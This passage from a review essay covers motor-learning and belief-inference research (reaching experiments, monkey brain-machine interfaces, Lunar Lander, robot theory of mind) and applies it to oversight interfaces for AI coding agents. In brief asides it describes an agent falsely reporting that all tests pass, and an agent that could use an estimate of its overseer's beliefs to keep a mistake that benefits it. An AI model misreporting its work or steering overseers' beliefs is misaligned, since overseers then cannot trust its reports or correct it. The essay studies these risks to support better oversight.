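At the start, the groups learned equally from the test push. Later, people whose forces tended to persist learned more from it, while those whose forces kept switching learned less. In another experiment, with 16 people, sensitivity to one size of error rose while sensitivity to a different size fell. Herzfeld and colleagues concluded that people store a memory of the errors they have experienced and use it to set how much they learn from each kind. If so, a person's update rate varies with the kind of error, and an interface can't estimate it as a single number.

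Later results conflict with this account. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* found that recent error history had no effect on error sensitivity. It examined implicit adaptation, which happens without intention, so consistency might still affect deliberate strategies. *Experience of After-Effect of Memory Update Reduces Sensitivity to Errors* gave two groups equally consistent disturbances. The 2014 account predicts that learning should have sped up in both groups, but it sped up in neither. It is therefore unclear how much consistency alone raises the learning rate.

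### Blaming the tool or one's own arm

A person who makes an error also has to decide what caused it, and that decision changes what they expect on the next attempt. Berniker and Kording, in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, give the example of a stone that lands short. If the thrower decides the stone is heavy, they should throw that stone harder with either arm. If they decide their right arm is weak, they should put more effort into everything they do with that arm and change nothing about the left.

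Berniker and Kording built a mathematical model in which a person divides an error between their body and the world, assigning more of it to whichever they are less sure about. One parameter sets how changeable the world is compared with the body. The model fitted best with this parameter at 0.4, which means the body is more changeable than the world.

Berniker and Kording then compared their model with other researchers' published experiments. In one, people learned to reach inside a rotating room and then switched arms. The model's paths differed from the real ones by 3.8 millimetres on average, compared with 10.0 for a version that assumed people blamed only the world and 16.7 for one that assumed they blamed only the body. For an experiment with a weight strapped to the arm, the model did little better than the world-only version, with errors of 16.5 and 17.3 millimetres. Berniker and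 Kording also chose the 0.4 to fit the data, and they had to spin their simulated room five times as fast as the real one. The results make it plausible that people divide blame between the body and the world, but they don't show that people compute the division in this way.

Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2008), in *Reach adaptation*, tested whether people who practise with a robot learn about the tool or revise the model of their own arm. They found that people did some of both, and revised the arm model more when the robot's forces built up gradually. An experiment that Berniker and Kording discuss is consistent with this. People who felt a sudden force transferred some of their learning to the other arm, as expected if they attributed the force to the world, but people who felt a gradual force transferred little.

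Past experience also affects whether learning carries over to a new movement. In *Generalization of Motor Learning Depends on the History of Prior Action*, people who learned to control a rotated cursor with the whole arm did better when they later used the wrist. Practice with the wrist didn't help the arm, and arm training didn't help the wrist in people who had used the wrist beforehand.

The developer from the earlier example faces a similar choice after finding a false "all tests pass". They might conclude that the agent's reports are unreliable, that their own instructions were vague, or that one of the tests is faulty. If they blame their instructions, they may write better ones without correcting their belief that 95% of the reports are right. An interface that records only whether the developer saw the failure would not show that this belief was unchanged.

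### Recognising a familiar situation

People can also change their behaviour quickly by judging that they are back in a familiar situation. Someone about to lift a box uses its size and material to decide whether to treat it as heavy or light, drawing on what they learned from similar boxes. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) presents a theory in which such judgements about context control all motor learning. In this theory, a person keeps a separate memory for each context and estimates the probability that each context currently applies. Those probabilities determine how much each memory contributes to the next movement and how much the next error changes that memory.

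On this theory, a person can adapt without learning anything new. Suppose someone has separate memories for a force to the left and a force to the right, and thinks each is equally likely. The two expectations cancel, so the person pushes neither way. Feeling the leftward force once could convince them that it is back, and they would compensate strongly on the next reach. A researcher who applied the one-rate rule to that jump would report a very high learning rate, although both memories had barely changed.

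The theory explains the expectation that came back in the channel experiment with a single learning mechanism, whose memories return when the person believes the old context has returned. A summary from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute contrasts this with the usual account, in which slow memories outlast fast ones. Experiments by Heald and colleagues also confirmed their predictions that the right trigger could bring back an old memory and that how much a person learns from a single trial depends on context.

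Rival theories explain parts of the same evidence. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* argues that people link cues to movements through the same kind of learning that leads an animal to expect food after a tone. That account is simpler, but in its basic form it does not explain why old expectations return or why relearning is fast. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* offers an alternative from control engineering, which also allows for internal changes that do not immediately affect behaviour.

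The best way to correct an overseer's outdated expectation depends on which of these theories is right. If the expectation survives as a slow memory, more practice should gradually weaken it. If it survives because the overseer mistakes the present situation for an earlier one, a clear sign that the situation is different might work better. *Structuring the World*, a review of how people learn structure, notes that people rarely have reliable information about when a context has changed.

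### Practice that teaches little

More feedback during practice does not always produce a better internal model. Heuer and Sülzenbrück (2013), in *Towards mastery of complex visuo-motor transformations*, reviewed experiments with a sliding lever like those used in keyhole surgery. The lever pivots, so its tip swings in the opposite direction to the hand. The researchers measured how well people understood the lever by having them use it without seeing the tip.

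People learned a more accurate internal model when the conditions of practice made it hard to steer continuously by eye than when they made it easy. Someone who can watch a tool's tip and correct it as they go has little need to predict where it will move. Similarly, an overseer who watches every step of an agent's work and fixes each fault as it appears could get good results at the time but have a poor idea of what the agent would do alone. Nobody in these experiments was supervising an AI, so they give a reason to test whether the same is true of overseers but don't show that it is.

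The kind of feedback people receive also affects whether they revise their predictions or only their actions. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* compared people who could see how far they had missed with people who learned only whether they had succeeded. Both groups changed their movements. Afterwards the researchers asked participants where their hand was. Those who had seen their errors placed it 8.8 degrees away from its actual position, which shows that their expectations about their own movements had shifted. Those who had learned only whether they had succeeded showed no significant shift.

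### A belief that experience does not correct

People can keep a wrong model despite a lifetime of observation. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), McCloskey, Washburn and Felch asked people what happens to an object that someone drops while walking. Many answered that it falls straight down from the point where the person let go. In fact it keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of that point.

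Most people have often seen a moving person drop something. McCloskey and colleagues traced the mistaken belief that the object falls straight down to a visual illusion. We tend to judge the falling object against the person who was carrying it, and since both move forward together, the object seems to drop vertically. Each new observation then appears to confirm the belief.

In the learning rule, a person corrects a share of the error, *p* − *x*(*n*), but they can only correct an error they perceive. If the error looks like zero to them, they learn nothing, whatever their learning rate. The developer who never reruns the tests is in the same situation, and will grow more certain with experience without becoming more accurate.

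### From reaching to overseeing an AI

The after-effect is the part of this work that an oversight interface could use most directly. A developer who has learned that an agent often breaks database code will check that code carefully. If the company behind the agent fixes the fault and the developer keeps checking just as carefully, the leftover caution suggests that they still expect the fault. This is weaker evidence than a missed reach, because the developer may keep checking simply because database mistakes are serious. The virtual channel, which measured what people expected without showing them an error, also suggests a design for probes. An interface could ask an overseer to predict the agent's next action and withhold the answer until the series of questions is over, so that the answers don't change the expectations being measured.

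Old expectations can return, which is a reason to repeat such a test some time after correcting an overseer, particularly if the correction was brief. Reaching experiments can't show whether beliefs about an AI return in the same way.

The learning rates from these experiments should not be applied to people overseeing AI. Someone reaching for a target sees the size and direction of the error within a second. A false test report from an agent has no such size or direction, and a single one is compatible with an agent that is right 95% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. A developer may also discover the fault weeks later, when several other things have changed and the cause is hard to identify.

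Often there is no feedback at all, and under the learning rule this could leave a much larger error. Suppose the person facing the 30-degree rotation forgets 2% of their learning on every trial, as before, but sees the result of only every tenth reach. The remaining error never falls below about 12.8 degrees, compared with 2.7 when they see every result. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that motor memories fade mainly through trials without error feedback, and much less with time. Beliefs about a machine may fade in a comparable way, as they did among the drivers in Beggiato's road study.

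People can also correct their beliefs about an AI from what they hear or read about it, which the learning rule doesn't account for. If a colleague tells the developer that 30% of the reports are false, the developer might change their estimate at once. Reading a correct description had a similarly quick effect on the drivers in Beggiato's simulator.

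## Recovering a wrong internal model from control signals

In the reaching experiments, researchers found out what people expected by changing the robot's behaviour without warning. An oversight interface can rarely do this, because the overseer needs the AI to behave normally. Other researchers have written algorithms that estimate a person's or animal's internal model from the commands they give during ordinary use.

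An action that looks wrong in the real system may make sense in the system the person believes they are controlling. Suppose a player in a computer game with confusing controls wants to reach a target on the right but presses a key that moves them up. The choice was sensible if the player thinks this key moves them right. A program that knows where the player wants to go can search for beliefs under which the whole series of key presses makes sense.

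The algorithms treat everything in the earlier formula for an overseer's action, *a* = *D*(*f̃*, *o*, *c*), as known except the internal model *f̃*, and solve for *f̃*. If one of those assumptions is false, the error carries over into the estimate of what the person believes.

### Two monkeys and a cursor

In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) tested the idea on two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys used a brain-machine interface, which turned activity in the brain's movement area into cursor movements. Electrodes recorded an average of 26 neurons or small groups of neurons in one monkey and 39 in the other, about 30 times a second. On each trial, the monkey moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 surrounding targets and received water if it succeeded. Both monkeys succeeded nearly every time, taking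 less than a second on average.

Golub and colleagues had set the rule that linked neural activity to the cursor, so they knew it exactly:

*x*(*t*) = *A* · *x*(*t* − 1) + *B* · *u*(*t*) + *b*

Here *x*(*t*) is the cursor's position and velocity at step *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the recorded neural activity. *B* sets how strongly each neuron pushes the cursor and in which direction. *A* works out the new position from the previous position and velocity, and *b* is a fixed adjustment. The researchers assumed that the monkey predicts the cursor with a rule of the same form, but with its own values:

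*x̃*(*t*) = *Ã* · *x̃*(*t* − 1) + *B̃* · *u*(*t*) + *b̃*

A simplified example with three neurons shows how the two rules can differ.

| Active neuron | Actual push on the cursor | Push the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|
| First | Right | Right |
| Second | Up | Up |
| Third | Up | Up and to the right |

Suppose the target is diagonally up and to the right. The monkey activates the third neuron, expecting the cursor to go directly to the target, but under the real rule it goes straight up, 45 degrees off. If the target is straight up and the monkey activates the second neuron, both rules send the cursor straight up, as the monkey expects.

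To estimate *Ã*, *B̃* and *b̃*, the researchers needed to know where the monkey thought the cursor was. A new target took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other, so the monkeys were always acting on an outdated view of the screen. But their commands pointed at the target more accurately from the cursor's current position than from the earlier positions they could have seen, so they were evidently predicting its movement. The method therefore starts from the last position the monkey could have seen and applies the monkey's rule to the commands it has issued since.

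The other main assumption is that the monkey aims straight at the target from the position it has predicted:

*G* = *p̃*(*t*) + *α*(*t*) · *ṽ*(*t*) + noise

*G* is the position of the target, and *p̃*(*t*) and *ṽ*(*t*) are the position and velocity the monkey expects. The multiplier *α*(*t*) can take any non-negative value at each step, so the method assumes nothing about the speed the monkey intends. An algorithm then searches for the values of *Ã*, *B̃* and *b̃* that best fit both the recorded activity and the assumption that the monkey aims straight at the target. Golub and colleagues call this internal model estimation.

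The researchers fitted the models to some trials and tested them on others. For each test trial, they used the models to calculate the expected movement from the neural activity and the delayed view of the cursor, without using the target. They then compared how far the actual and expected movements would have missed the target. The mismatch between the monkeys' models and the real mapping explained about 65% of the cursor errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other).

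On most trials the cursor went fairly straight to the target, and the two rules gave similar predictions. On a minority it wandered, but the monkey's neural activity, interpreted through the fitted model, still pointed at the target. The method could therefore distinguish a wrong internal model from inattention, which an observer might have blamed for the wandering.

The models also passed a test that the researchers had not fitted them to. Under the models, the monkeys intended the cursor to be steadier before a target appeared, and faster afterwards, than it actually was. Both intentions suit the task, which supports the view that the models captured something about the monkeys' expectations.

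### Noise, inability and a better mapping

One objection from the study's reviewers, which eLife published with the paper, was that the monkeys might understand the interface but be unable to produce the activity it required. A monkey that could push the cursor only up, down, left or right would have to zigzag towards a diagonal target, however good its internal model. In response, Golub and colleagues checked the monkeys' movements and found a nearly continuous range of directions, with gaps typically less than a quarter of a degree. The monkeys' aiming errors were much larger than these gaps. Some patterns of activity may still have been harder to produce than others, but the monkeys could move the cursor in any direction they needed.

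Another objection was that noise could make a fitted rule look better than the real mapping even if the monkey understood that mapping perfectly. Neurons fire somewhat unpredictably, and when their fluctuations are correlated, a fitted rule can reduce errors just by cancelling out those fluctuations.

Golub and colleagues used a simulation to test whether noise could explain why the real commands produced smaller errors under the fitted model than under the real mapping. They averaged the recorded activity for each of 32 directions to get the commands of an imaginary monkey with a perfect model, then added noise taken from the real recordings. These simulated commands produced larger errors under the fitted model, so noise of this kind could not account for the result.

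The reviewers also asked why anyone should regard the fitted model as the monkey's beliefs, rather than as a better mapping that the researchers should have used to drive the cursor from the start. Golub and colleagues agreed that the fitted model might improve cursor control, but they did not test this. The same question arises for any method that infers beliefs from behaviour, because beliefs that make someone's behaviour look sensible may only be a convenient summary of that behaviour.

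### Changing the mapping

An experiment with one of the monkeys provides a partial answer. In each of 36 sessions, the monkey completed about 170 successful trials with the original mapping before the researchers changed it. In 20 sessions, they rotated by 60 degrees the directions in which half the neurons pushed the cursor. The new mapping stayed in place for an average of 365 successful trials. Throughout each session, the researchers re-estimated the monkey's model from the latest 48 trials.

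The estimated model moved gradually towards the new mapping. In 33 sessions the researchers later restored the original mapping, and the estimate moved back. Learning would produce this pattern, but a fixed limit on the monkey's neural activity would not. *Constraints on neural redundancy* later used the same estimation method to account for differences between the mapping an animal assumes and the real one.

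A mismatch remained at the end of the trials with the new mapping and at the end of the trials with the restored one. A mismatch had also existed before the change, when the monkey was succeeding nearly every time, and it showed no sign of shrinking. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare to make the monkey improve a model that was already good enough. An overseer whose AI seldom fails could likewise see too few errors to correct a mistaken model of it.

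Estimating the model from 48 trials at a time also limits how precisely the method can date a change. Just after a switch, most of those trials still come from the old mapping. A monkey can complete 48 trials in a few minutes, but a developer might take days to make 48 comparable decisions about an agent.

### What the cursor's path leaves out

Golub and colleagues repeated the estimation with the cursor's velocity in place of the neural activity. The resulting models did not explain the errors. The errors measured through these models were about as large as the actual cursor errors, or larger. The same happened when the researchers shuffled the neural activity in a way that left every cursor movement unchanged.

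In the three-neuron example, activating either the second or the third neuron moves the cursor straight up, but the monkey expects the two to have different results. A program given only the cursor's movements has to interpret every upward movement the same way, so it can't detect that the monkey sometimes meant to go up and sometimes diagonally. The neural commands contained the information needed to detect the wrong belief, but the interface discarded it when it turned dozens of neural signals into a single movement.

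### Inferring beliefs from a player's buttons

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, recovered internal models from people's behaviour without recording their brains. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that a person usually chooses the action that seems best but sometimes chooses another. If *s* is the current situation, the probability of choosing action *a* is:

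*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

In this formula, called a softmax rule, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value the person places on the action, including its later consequences, and the sum covers all available actions. Suppose a player is landing a spacecraft and can fire the engine now or wait. If they believe the craft is falling slowly, they might value firing at 1 and waiting at 2, which gives a 73% chance that they wait. If they know it is falling fast, they might value firing at 3 and waiting at 0, which gives a 5% chance that they wait. With these invented numbers, the player is about 15 times as likely to wait if they believe the craft is falling slowly.

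A program could explain any series of actions by making up suitable values, so it needs a rule that links the values to beliefs. This is the soft Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *E*[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* · *V*(*s*′)], where *V*(*s*) = log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

*R* is the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ by taking action *a*. *V* is the value of being in a situation, and *γ* determines how much later rewards count. *E* is the average over the possible next situations, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Those believed probabilities are the internal model. A player who underestimates how fast the spacecraft falls will therefore overvalue waiting.

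The program searches for the internal model and set of values that make the observed actions most probable. Ideally the values would satisfy the equation exactly, but in practice Reddy and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the values depart from it.

The program also has to know the person's rewards, meaning what they are trying to achieve. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work without this knowledge, but that finding the correct internal model would then usually be too difficult. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that data on behaviour cannot in general reveal both a person's rewards and how they turn rewards into actions.

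Even with known rewards, a single task is not enough to identify the player's internal model. The player who presses "up" when the target is on the right may think that "up" moves them right, or that "up" moves them towards the target, wherever it is. If the target is now above them and they press "left", only the first belief explains both presses, because a player who held the second would have pressed "up" again. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals but the same controls. They also tried restricting the search to outcomes that some real action could produce.

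The first tests of the method used simulated players, whose beliefs were known. Some of these players had mixed up the controls on a grid of 49 squares, and the estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as the number of target squares increased. Another player believed the object it was steering had no inertia, so it kept overshooting the target, and the method correctly recovered this belief.

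### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known rewards. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it.

Seven numbers controlled the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. To estimate what the players believed, the researchers drew 100 random combinations of values and used the program to find the combination that best explained the players' actions. Game speed mattered far more than the other numbers, and the players' actions would have been closer to ideal in a slower game, as though they underestimated how quickly the spacecraft would respond and fall.

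In the assisted rounds, the program used this internal model to infer where the player meant each command to take the spacecraft, then chose the real action that would have the most similar effect. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

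This shows that the recovered model was useful, but not that the players held the belief it describes. The assistance also made the spacecraft move 30% more slowly on average, which would help anyone who found the game too fast. A player might know exactly how the spacecraft moves and still be unable to respond in time. One reviewer raised this possibility about the grid experiments in the published NIPS reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). The problem is more serious for Lunar Lander, because real people had to play it at speed.

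Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the players' true internal models. They add that people might understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. An overseer could do the same with an AI, and teaching them about it would not help much if they already knew the facts but lacked the time to use them.

The results also provide little evidence about differences between people. The program assisted each participant using a model fitted to the earlier players, then checked it against that participant's own unassisted play and arrived at the same model. This suggests that the players shared a tendency, but it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two people who misunderstood the game in different ways.

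Reddy and colleagues list the size of the internal model as a limitation. In their continuous tasks, where positions and speeds can take any value, the models had at most seven parameters, and fitting larger ones would require better ways to choose between competing explanations. The method also assumes that the person's internal model stays fixed during data collection. That may be reasonable for someone who has used a system for a long time, but it is doubtful for a beginner or for an overseer whose AI has just changed.

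### Rich and sparse signals

Reddy and colleagues could rely on behaviour alone partly because they had the player's button presses. A button press is the player's command before the game's physics acts on it, so it corresponds to the monkeys' neural activity rather than to the cursor's path. The failed cursor analysis is equivalent to watching the spacecraft fly without knowing which buttons the player pressed.

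The Lunar Lander program also had a much easier search. In the monkey study, *B̃* alone contained two numbers for each neuron or group, or about 52 for the first monkey. In Lunar Lander, only one number mattered much, and the researchers knew what every player was supposed to achieve. They also made a more modest claim, showing that a slower version of the game explained people's actions better than the real one did, without estimating how much of the players' error came from false beliefs.

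The first lesson for an oversight interface is to record what the overseer does as well as how the job turns out. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the agent succeeds, we can learn little from the finished code about what the developer expected. The wording of the request, the files they opened and the tests they reran are better evidence, closer to the monkeys' neural commands. For example, a developer who warns the agent not to touch the database presumably thinks it has access.

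Even a full record would contain far less data. The first monkey's electrodes produced nearly 800 numbers a second, while a developer might approve or reject a few changes an hour, and each click has only two possible values. The interface would therefore have to select from a small number of possible beliefs, or gather data for a long time on the assumption that the developer's beliefs had not changed.

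The assumptions about goals and information are also harder to defend for developers than for the monkeys, who wanted to hit a visible target and saw one cursor. One NIPS reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a specified reward in a real application, and developers vary in how much they mind a bug. They also choose what to read. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, describes an approach that treats gathering information as costly and estimates the cost from people's choices, so analysts don't have to assume that a person has taken in everything available.

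### Estimating a model while it changes

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, dropped the assumption that a person's internal model stays the same. They let it change after every observation:

*θ*(*t* + 1) = *f*_L(*θ*(0), *x*(0), …, *x*(*t* + 1), *u*(0), …, *u*(*t*))

Here *θ*(*t*) is the person's internal model at step *t*, *x* is the state of the world, *u* is the person's action, and *f*_L is the person's way of learning. The learning rules from the reaching experiments, such as correcting a fixed share of each error, are simple examples of *f*_L. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models use, to find a rule that made people's successive actions as probable as possible, rather than choosing one in advance.

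The calculation is demanding because a person whose beliefs have changed will plan differently, so the program must solve a new planning problem at every step. Tian and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the system responds in proportion to commands and that the penalty for being away from the goal grows with the square of the distance. Under those assumptions, a formula gives the best action for any internal model.

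The researchers tested the method on simulated people who learned in different ways. One adjusted its beliefs a little after every observation, and another ignored errors below a certain size. The researchers knew what these learners believed, so they could check the program's estimates, which improved as it got better at predicting the learners' actions. A simulated robot then used the estimates to teach the learners how it moved. It corrected their beliefs much faster than unassisted practice did, although in one task the learner that ignored small errors never learned enough for the robot to stop helping.

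Real people guided a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam, while the software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people practised without help so the researchers could fit a learning rule, and another ten took part in the main study. In the teaching condition, the robot combined each person's command with its own and exaggerated the drift at first, making the drift easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to ideal with teaching than without.

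After being taught, the participants did not report understanding the arm better or performing better. They had used each version for only about three minutes. They may have learned without realising it, or they may have adjusted their movements without understanding why. The study can't show which, because the researchers had no direct measure of the participants' internal models and used the quality of their commands as a substitute.

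The program also used one average learning rule for everyone. If people planned short-sightedly or had another bias that the method left out, the network would compensate by attributing the wrong beliefs to them. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence people in unintended ways.

A robot could also influence a person deliberately. In some simulations, the person and the robot preferred different goals, and a robot that accounted for the person's learning worked harder early on to change the person's mind. The researchers assumed that the robot knew best. An AI agent with a similar estimate of its overseer's beliefs could learn which actions would preserve a mistake that benefits the agent, which is a reason not to give the agent that estimate.

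### Detecting a switch from a few clicks

A program may need less data if it has only a few possible beliefs to choose from. In *Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction*, Wu, Zhang and Jokinen asked ten people to play a warehouse manager who scans boxes of electronic waste. In each of 12 rounds, participants could use up to four sensors, each at a cost, before accepting or rejecting a box. A table showed what the readings implied. For the first five rounds, the table left out one sensor, either radio frequency or magnetic resonance imaging. After that, everyone received a complete table.

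The researchers therefore knew what each person had been told and when that information changed. They trained simulated players on each of the three tables and compared them with the real participants. For each round, the program used only the set of buttons the person had clicked, ignoring order and repetition. Its accuracy in identifying the right table rose over the first five rounds, dropped when the table changed, then recovered.

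The drop occurred because the program kept its earlier conclusions until several rounds of new evidence overturned them. An interface that had spent months learning what an overseer believes could also be slow to revise its conclusions. The program also ran too slowly for real-time use. It started with a list of all three possible tables, but an overseer may hold a belief that the designers never thought to include.

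### Forgetting, and acting against a belief

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) consider people who understand a system correctly but forget what they have seen. A simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze, then has to walk to the exit marked with the same object. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of losing each memory of having seen it. Users with poor memories go back to check, and users with no memory guess without looking.

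The program uses the user's actions to estimate both how forgetful the user is and what they currently remember. It keeps many hypotheses about the user's memory and, after each action, gives more weight to those under which that action was likely. The average error in its estimate of forgetfulness fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one example, the program was temporarily unable to distinguish a 40% chance of forgetting from a 60% chance, because both led to similar behaviour.

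An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful what to do. A similar distinction could help in an interface for overseers, since an overseer who has forgotten an agent's known weakness may need only a reminder. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users, who forgot and made decisions exactly as the program assumed. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) also simulates its user, who, like Golub's monkeys, predicts the cursor's position to compensate for delayed perception. These simulations show how someone with certain beliefs could behave, but not that a real person holds those beliefs.

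All of these methods also assume that people act on what they believe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes failures of that assumption in an AI agent moving around a grid. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, yet still tried to go that way. Inferring the agent's beliefs from its moves alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that it didn't know about the wall. The same approach would misjudge a developer who approves a report out of habit despite knowing that it may well be false.

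## Inferring what a person believes about a robot or software agent

A coding agent chooses its own next step, unlike a cursor or a simulated spacecraft, which moves only according to its controls and physics. An overseer who wants to predict the agent therefore has to consider its goal as well as how it responds to commands. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to them. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) credits a 2002 paper by Scassellati with the first systematic attempt to bring the idea into robotics.

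A program that estimates what a person believes about an agent has a second-order mental model, which is a model of the person's model of the agent. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gives the example of a robot R that thinks an observer O thinks R's goal is G. In the notation used earlier, the program still estimates *f̃*, but *f̃* now includes the person's expectations about what the agent will choose to do.

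One way to model a person's beliefs about a robot is to simulate what the person should have learned from what they saw. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) calls this open-loop modelling, because the person's later actions are not used to correct the estimate. The alternative is to infer the beliefs from the person's actions, as the methods for recovering internal models do.

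Brooks and Szafir imagine people walking past a robotic arm packing a box. A simulation of each person's beliefs would start from what that person had seen the arm do, whereas a program that infers beliefs from actions would measure how much room the person gives the arm. Someone who is sure the arm will stay near the box might walk close by, while someone who thinks it could swing elsewhere would keep well away.

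### Simulating what a person has seen

In a classic test of children's theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a basket. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers questions like this from video. The system tracks who handles each object and assumes that people keep a belief until they see something that contradicts it.

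In scenes filmed by four cameras, the system correctly answered 81% of 200 questions about where a person thought a cup was. Picking at random among cups of the same colour and material was correct 39% of the time. With a single camera, the system was right in 93% of the cases where the person's belief was false, compared with 53% for guessing.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot following a simulated person through a house where most of the objects had moved. The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, based on what they could have seen along their route. Its estimates were off by about 0.36 metres per object on average. But the simulated person had perfect perception and updated beliefs in the same way as the robot. Real people can look at something without taking it in, as the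 Asiana crew did with the word "HOLD".

Both systems estimate beliefs about cups and furniture rather than about the robot. An oversight interface could use the same approach to estimate a developer's beliefs about the current state of an agent they oversee. It could record which of the agent's actions had appeared on the developer's screen and identify those the developer could not know about. Beliefs about the agent's reliability are harder to simulate because they also depend on what the developer believed at the start, which may come from experience with another agent or from something they have read.

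### Reading beliefs from movements

Brooks and Szafir tested the other approach, reading beliefs from actions, on 102 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person moved a circle across a small grid to a goal in the top row, taking turns with a virtual robot that started near the middle. They had to get past the robot without colliding with it. There were four types of robot:

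| Type | How it moves |
|---|---|
| Stationary | Stays where it is |
| Fixed-goal | Heads for the square where the participant started |
| Random | Moves at random |
| Chasing | Moves towards the participant |

Participants faced all four types in random order and made five successful crossings with each. Beforehand, the researchers explained how the robot would move, gave them a practice round, then showed them a sample position and asked which way the robot would go next. Anyone who answered incorrectly returned to the explanation and tried again until they got it right. This gave the researchers good reason to think they knew what each person believed.

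The program had to infer that belief from the person's moves. It calculated how good each possible move would be for each type of robot, adding 30 points for reaching the goal and subtracting 3 for each step. Brooks and Szafir chose these values to fit the data from ten participants, then tested the program on the other 92.

The program then turned these values into probabilities with the softmax rule described earlier, and combined the probabilities using Bayes' rule:

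*p*(*m* | *ξ*) ∝ *p*(*m*) · *p*(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *m*) · *p*(*a*₂ | *s*₂, *m*) · …

Here *m* is the type of robot the person believes they are facing, and *ξ* is the full record of situations *s* and moves *a*. The starting probability *p*(*m*) was 25% for each type. After every move, the program multiplies each type's probability by how likely someone who believed in that type would be to make that move, then rescales the four results to add up to 100%.

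Suppose a person moves to a square right beside the robot, and later does so again. The figures in this example are invented.

| Believed type | Chance of such a move | Probability after one | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 60% | 43% | 55% |
| Fixed-goal | 50% | 36% | 38% |
| Random | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Chasing | 10% | 7% | 2% |

After two such moves, there is a 92% chance that the person believes the robot is one of the two types that are safe to pass closely. The more likely of those two types has only a 55% chance of being the one the person has in mind.

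The real results had a similar pattern. The program's first choice was correct for 45.2% of crossings (25% by chance), and its top two choices included the correct type for 78.5% (50% by chance). It mostly erred by confusing the stationary robot with the fixed-goal one, or the random robot with the chasing one. A person can safely pass beside a robot that stays still or follows a known path, but a random or chasing robot might hit them. The method was therefore better at telling whether people thought the robot was safe to pass than at identifying the exact type they had in mind.

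The same limit would apply to an oversight interface. A developer who never reviews an agent's database changes may think the agent is good at database work, or may think it has no access to the database. The interface could warn that the developer is treating the agent as safe, but it could not identify from this behaviour which belief to correct.

Participants had been taught the correct model of each robot, so the study tested whether a program could infer beliefs, but not whether it could detect mistaken ones. Because belief and reality always matched, their effects are also hard to separate. Someone facing the chasing robot might have kept away because they expected it to chase them, or because they could see it getting closer. A stronger test would tell some people that a chasing robot was stationary and check whether the program detected the false belief. Brooks and Szafir also left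 out crossings that ended in a collision, where a mistaken belief would be most likely to show.

The program assumed that people's beliefs stayed the same during a crossing. Brooks and Szafir suggest relaxing this assumption by combining the two approaches. The program would simulate how a person's beliefs change, then correct that prediction using the person's actions. They had also hoped that estimating people's beliefs about the robot would make it easier to infer which goal people were heading for, but it made little difference.

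### Mistakes about what an AI has learned

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, came closer to detecting mistaken beliefs. People placed example cards to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Suppose red cards go in the first bin, blue in the second, and green in either. A teacher who knows this rule may keep showing red and blue cards without ruling out other explanations, such as a rule about shape, and may then think the learner has understood when it hasn't.

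The learner kept several models of the teacher that differed in how biased they assumed the teacher's reasoning was, and it gave more weight to the ones that predicted the teacher's choices. It also compared what it knew with what the teacher probably thought it knew. If the gap was large enough, the learner told the teacher what they seemed to be trying to teach and which other possibility it had not ruled out.

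Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners also sometimes made two statements, but did not model the teacher's beliefs. After two-statement feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards with the learner that modelled their beliefs. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

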